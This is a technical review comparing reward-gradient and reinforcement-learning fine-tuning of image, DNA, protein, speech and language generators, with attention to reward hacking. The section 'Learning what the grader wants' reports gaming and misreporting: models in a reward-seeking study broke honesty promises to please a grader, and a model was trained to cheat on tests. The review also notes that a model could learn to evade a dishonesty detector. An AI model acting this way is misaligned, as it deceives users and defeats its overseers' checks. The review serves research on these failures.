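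Other results on the same kind of task are harder to compare. *GeMPO* (2026), another RL method, reports higher gene expression than DRAKES. In *Continuous Diffusion Transformers for Designing Synthetic Regulatory Elements* (2026), a generator trained with DDPO reached an activity of 3.86, below DRAKES's 5.6, but it denoises continuous values and was trained differently from the start. *D-DOIT* (2026) treats DRAKES as a strong baseline but notes that it requires a differentiable reward.

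In the second DRAKES experiment, the generator was given a protein's three-dimensional shape and had to produce an amino-acid sequence that was stable and folded into that shape. A design counted as a success if one network predicted that it was stable and another that it would fold to within a small distance of the target. DRAKES raised the success rate from 34.4% to 78.6%. Without the KL penalty, every design had positive predicted stability, but only 34.1% were predicted to fold correctly, so the success rate was no better than before training. This happened because the learned score measured only stability, and training increased it at the expense of the required shape.

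Gradients are ill-defined for sampled discrete symbols, but a model can still be trained with the gradient of a smooth approximation. DRAKES does this, and the gradient was accurate enough to more than double the success rate for proteins. The claim in *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain* (2026) that only gradient-free methods can be used for discrete sequences is therefore too strong as a practical rule.

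### The value-gradient hypothesis

GRPO trains language models well, although classical theory suggests it should have trouble assigning credit over long texts because it has no critic. The explanation proposed by Asadulaev and colleagues, the value-gradient hypothesis, is that backpropagation through the generator already carries approximate information about how each hidden state affects the future reward.

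The value of a hidden state is the average reward that the generator will go on to receive from there, and the value gradient is its derivative with respect to that state. If generation were differentiable throughout, backpropagation would compute a signal λ_t at each position t:

λ_t = direct effect of h_t on the reward + (dh_{t+1}/dh_t) · λ_{t+1}

Here h_t is the hidden state. Averaged over the random draws that follow, λ_t equals the value gradient.

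GRPO differentiates something else, the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens multiplied by the advantage A. Its signal at position t is

λ̂_t = A · d log p_t/dh_t + Σ_{k>t} A · d log p_k/dh_t

The sum over later tokens is there because attention lets each position in a transformer use information from earlier ones. Changing the hidden state at one position therefore changes the probabilities at later positions, even if the sampled tokens stay the same. Asadulaev and colleagues point out that the sum has the same structure as the formula for λ_t, with attention connecting one position to the next.

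What GRPO leaves out is the path through the token itself. A different hidden state could have led to a different word, and that word would have changed everything after it. They bound the missing part of the derivative at each step by

C · √(H_t / log V)

where H_t is the entropy (the uncertainty of the choice at position t), V is the vocabulary size, and C is a constant that depends on the network. If the generator is almost certain of the next token, a small change won't alter the choice, so little is missing. They argue that pretrained models are nearly certain about most tokens.

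One problem with this argument is that the bound is loosest for tokens the generator is uncertain about, which are the ones where RL can teach it what to choose. The average entropy may therefore be low even when the bound is loose for the tokens that determine the reward.

The formulas also need a correction. They connect the final-layer hidden state at one position to the final-layer state at the next, but in a standard transformer, later positions attend to the lower-layer states of earlier positions, not their final-layer states. With the sampled tokens held fixed, the derivative between two final-layer states is therefore zero. Gradients can still flow between positions through attention, but the analysis would have to follow them through the lower layers.

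A more basic limit is that the learned score enters λ̂_t only through the number A. Another score that gave the same texts the same ratings would produce an identical backward pass, even if its derivatives were completely different. The derivatives in GRPO describe how the generator's states affect the probabilities of its own tokens. They can match the slope of the reward on average, because the likelihood-ratio and pathwise estimators agree under the right conditions, but a single text doesn't provide that slope.

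The experiments test only a small part of the hypothesis. Asadulaev and colleagues used 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of the language model OLMo-2 1B. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. The reward was the probability of the correct label, which is differentiable, so they could compute the true value gradient and compare it with GRPO's signal. To predict how much each checkpoint would gain from GRPO, they multiplied the usable part of the signal by a measure of how much the reward could still improve.

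The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. When the starting reward was added to the predictions, their correlation with the final reward was about 0.73, but a model's starting reward should help predict its final one anyway. The researchers describe the set-up as "partially toy-like". The answer was only one token long, so no credit could flow back through attention from later tokens. The experiment supports a way of choosing checkpoints on this task, but it doesn't test the explanation for GRPO's success on long texts.

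As further support, Asadulaev and colleagues cite *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which they describe as backpropagating through generation directly and getting better results than RL. SofT-GRPO does use Gumbel-softmax, and its model reasons in blends of tokens, but it is still a likelihood-ratio method. It stores the noisy totals log p_i + g_i for every blend and treats them as the random draws. Under the updated generator, the log-density of a stored total s_i is

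−(s_i − log p_i) − exp(−(s_i − log p_i))

which is differentiable with respect to the generator's weights. As *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) explains, training makes the stored totals more likely when the final answer earns a higher reward. The reward is again only a number, so SofT-GRPO's results are evidence for reasoning in blends and not for backpropagating the reward.

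## Which way exploits the faults of the score more?

Every learned score is high for some outputs that people would reject. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure, and both training methods can cause it. Researchers often expect reward-gradient training to cause more of it, because the gradient directly gives the direction of change that raises the score.

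### Small changes that add up

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the score changes at a rate of 0.01 as any one pixel changes. Moving a single pixel by 0.01 changes the score by only 0.0001. Moving every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that helps, raises the score by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point gain means people should prefer the new picture 73% of the time, yet they might not notice any difference. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most effects would cancel and the score would typically change by about 0.01. The derivative gives the right direction for all 10,000 pixels at once, while a single RL sample gives only the total effect of one random push. Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, also work by adding up many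 small effects.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, credit an earlier paper with the hypothesis that reward gradients are riskier. That paper proposed RL as the more robust choice. Xue and colleagues, who developed Advantage Weighted Matching, also state that optimisation with derivatives carries a higher risk of reward hacking. They cite a textbook for the efficiency of such optimisation but no source for the risk. Their experiments do not test the claim, because they include no reward-gradient method.

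Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) make the argument more precisely in *ReDiF*. They use RL to train a fast image generator to match a slower one, scoring it by comparing embeddings of the two generators' images. They note that both gradient estimators have the same average if the sampler is the same, but that the pathwise estimate follows the embedding network's derivative in every sample.

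### Why RL can find the same faults

Because the averages agree, RL also moves towards the coordinated change in the pixel example. About 10,000 scored pictures would be enough to estimate that change roughly, and a real generator would need fewer. With either method, training can exploit only patterns that the generator's weights can produce, and it favours patterns that raise the score for many prompts.

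Noise in the sampler removes some faults from the objective. Suppose the false part of the score is a ripple in each pixel, 0.0001 · sin(100u), where u is the distance from the pixel's current value. Its slope at u = 0 is 0.01, as before, and moving every pixel to the top of its ripple would raise the score by 1. If the sampler adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, the average height of the ripple shrinks by the factor

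exp(−(100σ)²/2)

With σ = 0.05, this factor is about 0.000004, so neither method can gain anything from the ripple. With σ = 0.001, it is 0.995, so the ripple remains almost unchanged. If the false slope is the same everywhere, no amount of noise removes it.

RL usually gets more of this protection, because it needs a sampler with random steps. Clark and colleagues used a sampler that is random only at the start. One of their failed experiments suggests that the derivatives of real scores can change over short distances. DRaFT-LV normally computes a new derivative of the score for each re-noised copy of a picture. To save computation, they tried reusing the original picture's derivative for all the copies. Training became unstable, possibly because the derivative at one picture was wrong for its near-copies.

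Other differences come from how people run the two methods. Reward-gradient training usually raises the score faster, so after the same number of updates it has had more opportunity to exploit the score's faults. Many reward-gradient methods also backpropagate through only the last denoising steps, which mostly affect fine detail and are where small coordinated patterns are easiest to add.

RL has a different weakness, which is that its noisier updates can change aspects of the picture that the score ignores. In the earlier example of a linear score and a d-dimensional Gaussian output, each update makes some progress along the gradient and also takes a random step in the other d − 1 directions. After S scored samples, the typical size of this sideways drift compared with the progress is

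drift / progress = √((d − 1)/S)

With d = 1,000, the drift after 1,000 samples is still as large as the progress. The KL divergence grows with the square of the total distance, so at that point RL has twice the KL divergence of pathwise training for the same gain in reward. This drift can damage the pictures, but it isn't reward hacking, because it doesn't raise the score.

### What reward gradients exploited

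When Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train on the LAION aesthetic score, the pictures improved at first and then collapsed to very similar, high-scoring images. The collapse alone doesn't show that the gradient caused it, because without a KL penalty the objective favours a loss of variety with either method. DRaFT also raised the score much faster than DDPO in this experiment, so it would have reached such a collapse much sooner.

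Clark and colleagues also used DRaFT to fool an image classifier. The prompt asked for a mouse, a bear or a dog, but the learned score was higher when a ResNet-50 classifier identified the animal as a cat. The pictures kept the shape of the requested animal but had cat-like textures. A person can see this change, unlike the invisible pattern in the pixel example. They attribute it to the classifier's reliance on texture. If they are right, RL could exploit the same weakness whenever some of its samples looked slightly more cat-like than others.

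The faults were just as visible with other scores. Training on HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic, and the generator sometimes added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When the reward favoured images that are hard to compress, overtraining produced strong textures and an octopus with more than eight arms.

Part of the improvement was nevertheless real, or at least shared between scores. DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 average by 0.077 when it trained on HPSv2 and by 0.018 when it trained on PickScore. Both scores come from fine-tuning the same CLIP model on human choices, so they may share some faults.

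### Reward hacking with numbers alone

Hong and colleagues showed that a generator can exploit a score without access to its derivative. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro-1B by RL with several rewards, for about 3,000 steps each. Training on HPS, a human preference score, produced vivid but oversaturated pictures with less accurate composition. Training on rewards from an object detector and a vision-language model that checks images against the prompt produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, but ratings of beauty and image quality fell. They show only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because the measurements collapsed soon afterwards.

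Under every reward, the generator made structural errors such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the scores didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such errors. HPS gave the picture without them a higher score in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, and the LAION aesthetic score did so in 42%. ImageReward was the best of the existing scores at 68%, counting ties as half. Training a generator on such scores does little to discourage these errors, whichever estimator is used.

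Tighkhorshid and colleagues also found that their reward kept rising after image quality had stopped improving. They attribute later drift to changes in the image that barely affect its embedding and so leave the score almost the same.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, attribute some reward hacking to a step that reward-gradient training lacks, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify noise in the score. They replace the advantage with

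A = sign(Δr) · |Δr|^(1 + γ)

where Δr is the reward minus the group average and γ is a positive constant. With γ = 1, for example, a group whose rewards are ten times as spread out gets advantages that are a hundred times as large. They then normalise over the whole batch to keep updates at a stable size. On FLUX.1-dev, the GenEval score was 67% with this method and 54% with DanceGRPO, using the same rewards and training settings. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the difference was only two points, 53% to 51%.

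The NVIDIA study by McAllister and colleagues provides evidence of drift. Without a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO's pictures changed style during training and turned cartoonish around epochs 670 and 1,000. Strong horizontal stripes appeared at epoch 830 and were gone by epoch 835. The researchers never saw such artefacts with finite-difference flow optimisation, even after equally long training, and they attribute them to Flow-GRPO's noisier updates. They call the stripes reward hacking, but they also infer from the stripes' disappearance that the reward probably penalised them slightly, in which case they would look more like drift than exploitation.

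The comparison paired epoch 830 of Flow-GRPO with epoch 70 of the new method, where their rewards were roughly equal. It gives no direct evidence about reward gradients, however, because both methods used only numerical rewards. The new method's pictures also got worse after around 200 epochs, becoming less varied and steadily more saturated in colour.

### Comparisons at equal reward

A fair test would train the same generator both ways, stop each run at the same learned score, and compare KL divergence, variety and human ratings. The available comparisons meet only some of these conditions.

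| Comparison | What the methods shared | Reward gradient | Scalar reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL and DRaFT-LV against DanceGRPO (Shen and colleagues) | Nearly equal HPSv2.1 after training | 3.1% and 4.7% excellent | 3.7% excellent |
| ReFL against DanceGRPO (Liang and colleagues) | Prompts and number of updates | HPSv3 of 15.51 | HPSv3 of 14.83 |
| True derivative against pairs (McAllister and colleagues) | Reward and rule for spreading the update over steps | 83.73 for prompt match | 84.25 for prompt match |
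| DRAKES without KL penalty against SEPO (Zekri and Boullé) | Original DNA generator | 0.31 match to natural DNA | 0.50 match to natural DNA |
| DiffRO against GRPO (Gao and colleagues) | Original speech generator | Stable | Deteriorated after about 1,500 steps |

The comparison by Shen and colleagues is the only one at nearly equal reward, and it shows no clear advantage for RL. But all three methods had barely raised HPSv2.1, so the result is weak evidence about heavy optimisation.

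McAllister and colleagues' test best isolates the effect of following the derivative. Results on their separate benchmark for prompt matching barely changed, but they should have dropped sharply if following the derivative led straight to adversarial patterns. The benchmark might still miss subtle patterns or a loss of variety.

The DNA result supports the concern about reward gradients, since SEPO reached higher predicted activity with more natural-looking sequences. The speech result suggests the opposite, although the two methods there used different rewards. None of these results compares outputs at equal KL divergence. They give good reason to expect reward gradients to exploit a score's faults sooner, but they don't show that the outputs are worse when both methods reach the same score.

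### KL penalties, early stopping and smaller adapters

McAllister and colleagues tested a KL penalty with Flow-GRPO and with their own method. The penalty clearly preserved variety in both, but it reduced prompt matching and preference scores to some extent. Their method needed a weaker penalty than Flow-GRPO for its best trade-off, so comparing two methods at the same β isn't necessarily fair.

Adjoint Matching's results on variety and DRAKES's results on proteins also suggest that, among reward-gradient methods, the objective matters as much as the estimator.

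Early stopping is simpler. The trainer saves copies of the generator during the run and uses one saved before the damage began. Choosing the right copy requires a measure other than the training score. Tighkhorshid and colleagues used FID, a statistical comparison between generated pictures and a reference set, to decide how long to train.

Clark and colleagues tried a third remedy, shrinking the trained low-rank adapter after training. If W is an original weight matrix and BA is the adapter's correction, the generator uses

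W + s · BA

with s between 0 and 1. At s = 0 it is the original model, and at s = 1 it is the fully trained one. For their large model, they chose s = 0.75. Like early stopping, this requires only one training run, whereas each strength of the KL penalty needs its own.

One experiment compared all three remedies by training DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 and measuring PickScore. Shrinking the adapter worked best, but the KL penalty covered only the last denoising step, so the experiment doesn't show that shrinking beats a penalty over all the steps. PickScore is also an imperfect substitute for human ratings. An adapter trained by RL could be shrunk too, but the experiment did not test that.

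Clark and colleagues tried two ways to preserve variety, and neither worked well. They randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training, but the images still collapsed. This is understandable for a linear predictor, because doing so leaves the ranking of pictures unchanged on average. They also added a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

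### Capped rewards and several scores

A capped reward stops increasing at a chosen level m:

r_capped = min(r, m)

When the score is capped at m, its derivative above m is zero, so reward-gradient training no longer pushes the generator to raise the score. In RL, all outputs above the cap get the same reward. The cap therefore removes the incentive to pursue extreme scores, but the generator can still exploit a fault to reach m.

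LeapAlign uses a cap of this kind, but probably few of its pictures reached it, so its good results are weak evidence that capping prevents reward hacking. A useful cap would have to be near the score at which human ratings stop improving, and finding that point requires a measure other than the training score.

Combining scores helps if they have different faults. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, HPS together with the object detector gave steadier and more balanced improvement than either alone. The structural errors remained because neither score detected them. McAllister and colleagues had more success with PickScore plus a vision-language model's rating of prompt match. This combination did better than either score alone on separate tests of prompt matching and human preference. Late in training, however, PickScore began to fall as colours became too saturated. A weighted sum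 allows this because a gain in one score can offset a loss in another.

McAllister and colleagues also got much better results by asking the vision-language model a separate question about each goal and adding the answers. When one question covered several goals, the easiest goal to judge seemed to dominate the rating.

Hong and colleagues instead added a score aimed at the fault they had found. ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and uses

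r = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities of the two answers. They tuned the wording of the question automatically with about 200 example pictures. The resulting score picked the better picture in 80% of the diagnostic pairs.

On the WISE benchmark, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58, lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55, and raised the overall result from 0.36 to 0.38. Training with HPS alone had already raised the overall result from the original model's 0.28, so training can improve a generator and exploit its score at the same time. ArtifactReward is also a learned score, and longer training could exploit its faults.

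### Gradient regularisation

Another remedy, developed for RL on language models, steers training towards regions where the reward is more likely to be accurate. It penalises the squared length of the objective's gradient with respect to the weights:

J(θ) − λ · |dJ/dθ|²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that small changes in the weights alter the expected reward a lot, so the penalty favours flatter solutions. Differentiating it exactly would require second derivatives, but two ordinary gradients at nearby weights give an approximation:

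d/dθ (½ · |g|²) ≈ [g(θ + h · g(θ)) − g(θ)] / h

where g = dJ/dθ and h is a small number.

The theory behind gradient regularisation links flat solutions to accurate reward models, and experiments in 2026 found that gradient length and reward accuracy were correlated. The method also did better than a KL penalty. Models trained with it won more comparisons judged by a GPT model, and training focused less on the format of answers to mathematics problems. It also prevented models from exploiting a language-model judge. These results concern RL on text. Gradient regularisation penalises steepness with respect to the weights, whereas the pixel example depends on steepness with respect to the picture, so its value for training image generators with reward gradients needs a separate test.

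### Learning what the grader wants

A language model may also learn that it is being graded and act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The exploitation described so far does not require such beliefs, because a generator can produce high-scoring textures without representing the score.

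Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards the behaviour the developer wants. To separate the two influences, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The first copy should have kept the promise more often than the second if the model followed only its developer's wishes, and less often if it followed the grader.

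They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. The early version broke the promise in 40% of test runs when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

A second set of tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as the type of quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the model's behaviour changed little over the run. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33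 to 86 percentage points.

These results show that scalar-reward RL can increase reward-seeking, but the study had no reward-gradient runs for comparison. The study's explanation doesn't depend on the likelihood-ratio estimator. Predicting what the grader will reward earns high rewards in many tasks, so reward gradients could strengthen this strategy too if the model already had some tendency to use it. Researchers could compare the methods directly by training two copies of a language model against the same learned score, one with straight-through gradients and one with RL, and giving both the test with invented documents once they reached the same reward. With either method, a model trained against a dishonesty detector could also improve its rating by becoming harder to detect instead of more honest.

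## Can the two ways be combined?

Some of the methods described earlier already combine the two ways. The α-order estimator averages a pathwise and a likelihood-ratio estimate, and one speech experiment added a DiffRO loss to a GRPO loss. Other methods use one way and take a single component from the other, such as a learned slope, a noise-reduction technique or a way of dividing up credit.

### Following the slope of a learned critic

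In robot control, the reward usually arrives as a number from a process that nobody can differentiate. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed how to train a policy with a gradient anyway. Their policy is a function a = μ(s) that turns a state s, such as the angles of a robot's joints, into an action a, such as a set of forces. A second function, the critic Q(s, a), learns to predict the total reward that follows if the robot takes action a in state s and then goes back to following the policy. Since the critic is differentiable, the chain rule gives

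dJ/dθ = E[(dμ(s)/dθ) · dQ(s, a)/da], with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(s)

This is the pathwise estimator with a critic in place of the learned score. If Q is the true expected reward, the formula gives the exact gradient. Silver and colleagues also prove that the ordinary policy gradient approaches this gradient as σ, the standard deviation of the policy's noise, shrinks to zero. The likelihood-ratio estimate becomes useless in that limit because its variance grows as 1/σ².

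*Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* compared the deterministic and stochastic gradients on a task with a quadratic cost and 10, 25 or 50 action dimensions. Both methods received only the numerical cost of each action and fitted a linear critic to those costs. The deterministic method used the critic's slope directly, while the stochastic method averaged over random actions. With 50 dimensions, the deterministic method's cost was several orders of magnitude lower. As with the linear score discussed earlier, solving for a slope takes far fewer ratings than averaging one-sample estimates. On three standard control tasks with few action dimensions, the deterministic method was only slightly better.

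Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, made the idea work with large neural networks. Their algorithm, DDPG, repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts with some added noise, so that it tries new actions. A buffer stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. The trainer draws a random batch from the buffer and computes a target for each entry, y = r + γ · Q′(s′, μ′(s′)). Here s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q′ and μ′ are copies of the two networks that change slowly.
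3. The critic's weights move to reduce (Q(s, a) − y)².
4. The policy's weights move in the direction that raises Q(s, μ(s)), using the formula above.

The slow copies stop the targets from shifting with every update of the critic. DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks using the same settings, but it learned very poorly in many environments without these copies. The buffer also lets an action's recorded outcome improve the critic long after the policy has changed.

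### An image score as a frozen critic

Suppose the state is a prompt, the action is a picture, and the episode ends after that one action. The target for DDPG's critic is then just the reward, so training the critic means fitting a network to rated pictures, which is how the LAION aesthetic predictor was made. The raters supplied only numbers, but the network trained to predict them is differentiable, and DRaFT used its gradient to train an image generator. Reward-gradient training on human ratings therefore already relies on scalar rewards. The main difference is that DDPG keeps refitting its critic to the policy's new actions, whereas people training image generators usually freeze the scoring network.

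A critic can have small errors in its predictions but much larger errors in its slope, like the rippled score described earlier. Silver and colleagues warn that the gradient of an approximate critic may not point uphill. They describe a type of critic that would avoid this, but fitting it exactly requires samples of the true slope, which are hard to get. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG's critic predicted returns accurately on simple tasks and less accurately on harder ones, though the policies were often still good.

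Uehara and colleagues point out that even when the original reward is accurate, using a differentiable substitute requires collecting data and training the substitute. It can also mean giving up useful knowledge. For example, simple networks can accurately predict some properties of molecules from "fingerprints", which are lists of chemical features, but the calculation that turns a molecule into its fingerprint has no derivative.

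The substitute may also predict too high a reward for poor outputs that differ from its training data. One remedy is to lower the predicted reward where training data is scarce. Another is to keep collecting ratings of the generator's current outputs, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summarisation, and refit the substitute.

### Correcting the critic where the policy uses it

Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, provide recent evidence that errors in the critic can matter more than the way its gradient travels. Their method, SQAM, trains flow policies, which turn noise into a robot's action over several steps. Adjoint Matching would carry the critic's gradient back through a Jacobian at every step. SQAM only rescales it:

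gradient at flow time τ = τ · dQ/da

Here τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action. On its own, this shortcut worked badly on tasks that involve handling objects. Dong and colleagues suspected errors in the critic at the actions the policy was generating, so they added a penalty to the critic's loss:

c · [Q(s, a_policy) − Q(s, a_data)]

The penalty lowers the predicted value of the policy's own action relative to a recorded one, and c sets its strength. It greatly improved results on two of the hardest object-handling domains. Two other methods helped little there. One fits the critic only on recorded actions, and the other penalises the distance between the policy's actions and recorded ones. Neither corrects the critic's value at the point where the policy uses the critic's slope.

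SQAM averaged a 75% success rate on the 50 simulated tasks of the OGBench benchmark, compared with 68% for the best earlier method. Its success rate was higher in the hardest domain (54% against 19%) but lower in an easier one (58% against 81%). Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned a large pretrained policy on a real two-armed robot. Out of 30 attempts at each of three tasks, SQAM succeeded 25, 15 and 13 times, compared with 15, 7 and 4 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Part of that gain came from practice on the robot, but SQAM was already ahead before then, with 20, 13 and 8 successes.

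### Using a substitute only to reduce noise

A critic's errors bias the policy gradient because the policy follows the critic's slope. Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, use a differentiable substitute c(x) without introducing this bias. Their estimator, LAX, is

estimate = [r(x) − c(x)] · d log p(x; θ)/dθ + (dx/dθ) · dc/dx

The first term is a likelihood-ratio estimate for the part of the reward that the substitute fails to predict. The second is a pathwise estimate for the substitute. Separating the terms shows why the bias cancels:

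E[r(x) · d log p/dθ] = dE[r]/dθ

−E[c(x) · d log p/dθ] = −dE[c]/dθ

E[(dx/dθ) · dc/dx] = dE[c]/dθ

The last two lines add up to zero for any substitute that meets the conditions of both estimators, leaving only the true gradient. A function like c, which changes an estimate's noise but not its average, is called a control variate. If c is constant, it is an ordinary baseline, and if c equals r, LAX becomes the pathwise estimator. Unlike an ordinary baseline, c can depend on the random draw, because the second term corrects the bias this would cause.

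The step score from earlier, whose true gradient at θ = 0 is 0.399, shows what this can save. Let the substitute be the straight line c(x) = 0.5 + kx. One LAX sample is then

|x|/2 − kx² + k

With k = 0, this is the likelihood-ratio estimate with its baseline, and the variance is 0.091. With k = 0.2, the variance falls to 0.011, so training needs about an eighth as many samples. Using only that line's slope would give a gradient of 0.2, about half the correct value. A bad substitute, such as k = −1, leaves the average correct but raises the variance to 2.9.

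Grathwohl and colleagues train the substitute to reduce this variance directly. Since its weights φ cannot change the average estimate, the derivative of the variance is simply

d Var(g)/dφ = E[d(g²)/dφ]

where g is the estimate for one of the generator's weights. A single sample is enough to estimate the right-hand side. DDPG's critic instead learns to predict returns, which doesn't necessarily give the least noisy gradient.

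For discrete choices, they developed a version called RELAX. In the three-word example with "horse", "dog" and "cat", let z be the list of noisy totals and b the word with the largest total. RELAX also draws a second list, z̃, from those that would have produced the same word. Its estimate is

[r(b) − c(z̃)] · d log p(b)/dθ + dc(z)/dθ − dc(z̃)/dθ

The reward model rates only the real word b, while the substitute uses the continuous totals. The two terms with z̃ sum to −dE[c]/dθ on average, which cancels the average of the term with z. RELAX can therefore use derivatives from a relaxation without the bias of Gumbel-softmax.

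RELAX did better than REINFORCE and an earlier method, REBAR, on a toy problem with one yes/no choice, where the two options had losses of about 0.249 and 0.251. REBAR uses the loss itself as the substitute and applies it to blends of the two options. The substitute RELAX learned had the correct slope over its whole range, while REBAR's had the correct slope over only part of its range.

If r is a learned score, an unbiased gradient estimate still trains the generator to exploit the score's faults. But r could instead be ratings that people give during training, with a network such as PickScore as the substitute c. Errors in the network would then add noise without changing the training objective. This would require a human rating for every picture used in an update.

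### Adjoint Matching without reward gradients

Adjoint Matching uses the derivative of the learned score to work out how a change in a noisy latent would affect the final reward. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) treats it as one instance of a shared objective for reward-based fine-tuning. The target for the model doesn't have to come from backpropagating the score, however. Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, estimate it from ratings alone. Their method, RAM, applies the likelihood-ratio formula to the latent x_t instead of the weights:

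slope of the expected reward at x_t = E[r(x₀) · d log p(x₀ | x_t)/dx_t]

Here p(x₀ | x_t) is the probability density of ending with picture x₀ when sampling continues from x_t. Normally this would be hard to calculate, but with the best possible control, fine-tuning changes only how likely each finished picture is. The relation between a picture and its noisy versions stays as it was in pretraining, when x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε. Bayes' rule then gives

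d log p(x₀ | x_t)/dx_t = [(1 − t)/t] · [v(x_t) − (ε − x₀)]

During training this formula is an approximation, because the current generator is not yet optimal.

In each update, the generator makes pictures with any sampler and the reward model rates them. The trainer mixes each picture with fresh noise eight times and trains the velocity network v_θ towards

target = v_ref(x_t) + r · [(ε − x₀) − v_θ(x_t)]

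where v_ref is the original network, r is the picture's advantage, and a stop-gradient holds the target fixed. Suppose a noisy latent could have come from either of two equally likely pictures, whose values of ε − x₀ in one direction are 1 and −1. Let v_ref and v_θ both be 0, and let the advantages be 0.1 and −0.1. The target is then 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the first picture and −0.1 × −1 = 0.1 for the second, so both updates move the velocity towards the better picture's value.

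The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective in this example is 0.0997. RAM comes close to it because the rewards are small, but the two can differ when rewards are large. RAM leaves out a term for how x_t affects the later penalty for steering away from the original model. Bergmeister and colleagues tried several ways to estimate this term, but on images they were either too noisy or needed a slow backward pass.

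They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards. The table gives results on test prompts, with the number of training steps in brackets. The text reward measures how accurately the requested words appear in the picture.

| Method | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 0.56 | 21.79 |
| Flow-GRPO | 95% (over 5,000) | 0.92 (1,200) | 23.31 (over 3,000) |
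| DiffusionNFT | 95% (900) | 0.96 (100) | 23.29 (1,400) |
| Advantage Weighted Matching | 83% (300) | 0.97 (200) | 23.39 (1,000) |
| RAM | 97% (270) | 0.97 (60) | 23.67 (300) |

RAM matched Flow-GRPO's best rewards in 34 to 50 times fewer steps. On GenEval, a RAM step took 0.66 GPU-hours, compared with 0.70 for Flow-GRPO, so most of this saving should carry over to computing time.

RAM's lead over the other two methods, Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT, is less certain. Bergmeister and colleagues retrained both with 48 prompts per step, whereas the original work on Advantage Weighted Matching used 72 and got better results. DiffusionNFT's paper reports 98% on GenEval. Bergmeister and colleagues also evaluated RAM with classifier-free guidance and the other two without it, because guidance lowered those methods' rewards.

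They credit RAM's lead to its regression target, but the algebra makes this doubtful. Differentiating RAM's loss with respect to v_θ gives

2r · [v_θ − (ε − x₀)] + 2(v_θ − v_ref)

This is the derivative of the Advantage Weighted Matching loss given earlier, with r as the advantage and β = 1. The new derivation explains why the update should work, but the difference in results probably comes largely from settings such as reward scaling, the strength of the pull towards the original model, and guidance.

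RAM works with object detectors and other rewards that have no derivative, but it can still raise the reward while lowering image quality. After training on text accuracy, its ImageReward score on separate prompts fell from 0.82 to 0.44. The scores of the retrained versions of DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching fell much further, to −0.97 and −0.85. Flow-GRPO's score rose to 0.95, but it had a lower text reward. Training RAM on GenEval or PickScore raised its ImageReward score.

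### Using a judge's gradients to assign credit

GRPO gives every token in a text the same advantage. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to divide the reward among the tokens and then trains by RL. The tasks are open-ended, such as giving medical advice, and a list of criteria describes a good answer. A language model judge answers "True" or "False" for each criterion. In most experiments, the judge is a frozen copy of the generator from before training.

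For every criterion that the answer meets, one backward pass through the judge gives the derivative of log P(True) with respect to each token's embedding e_t. The method multiplies this derivative by the embedding and converts the results into shares:

b_t = e_t · d log P(True)/de_t

share_t = exp(b_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(b_k/τ)

where τ is a temperature. The product b_t is a first-order estimate of how much log P(True) would fall if the embedding were set to zero. Each token receives its share of the reward for that criterion. The trainer adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the text, compares these sums across a group of answers, and applies PPO's clipped update.

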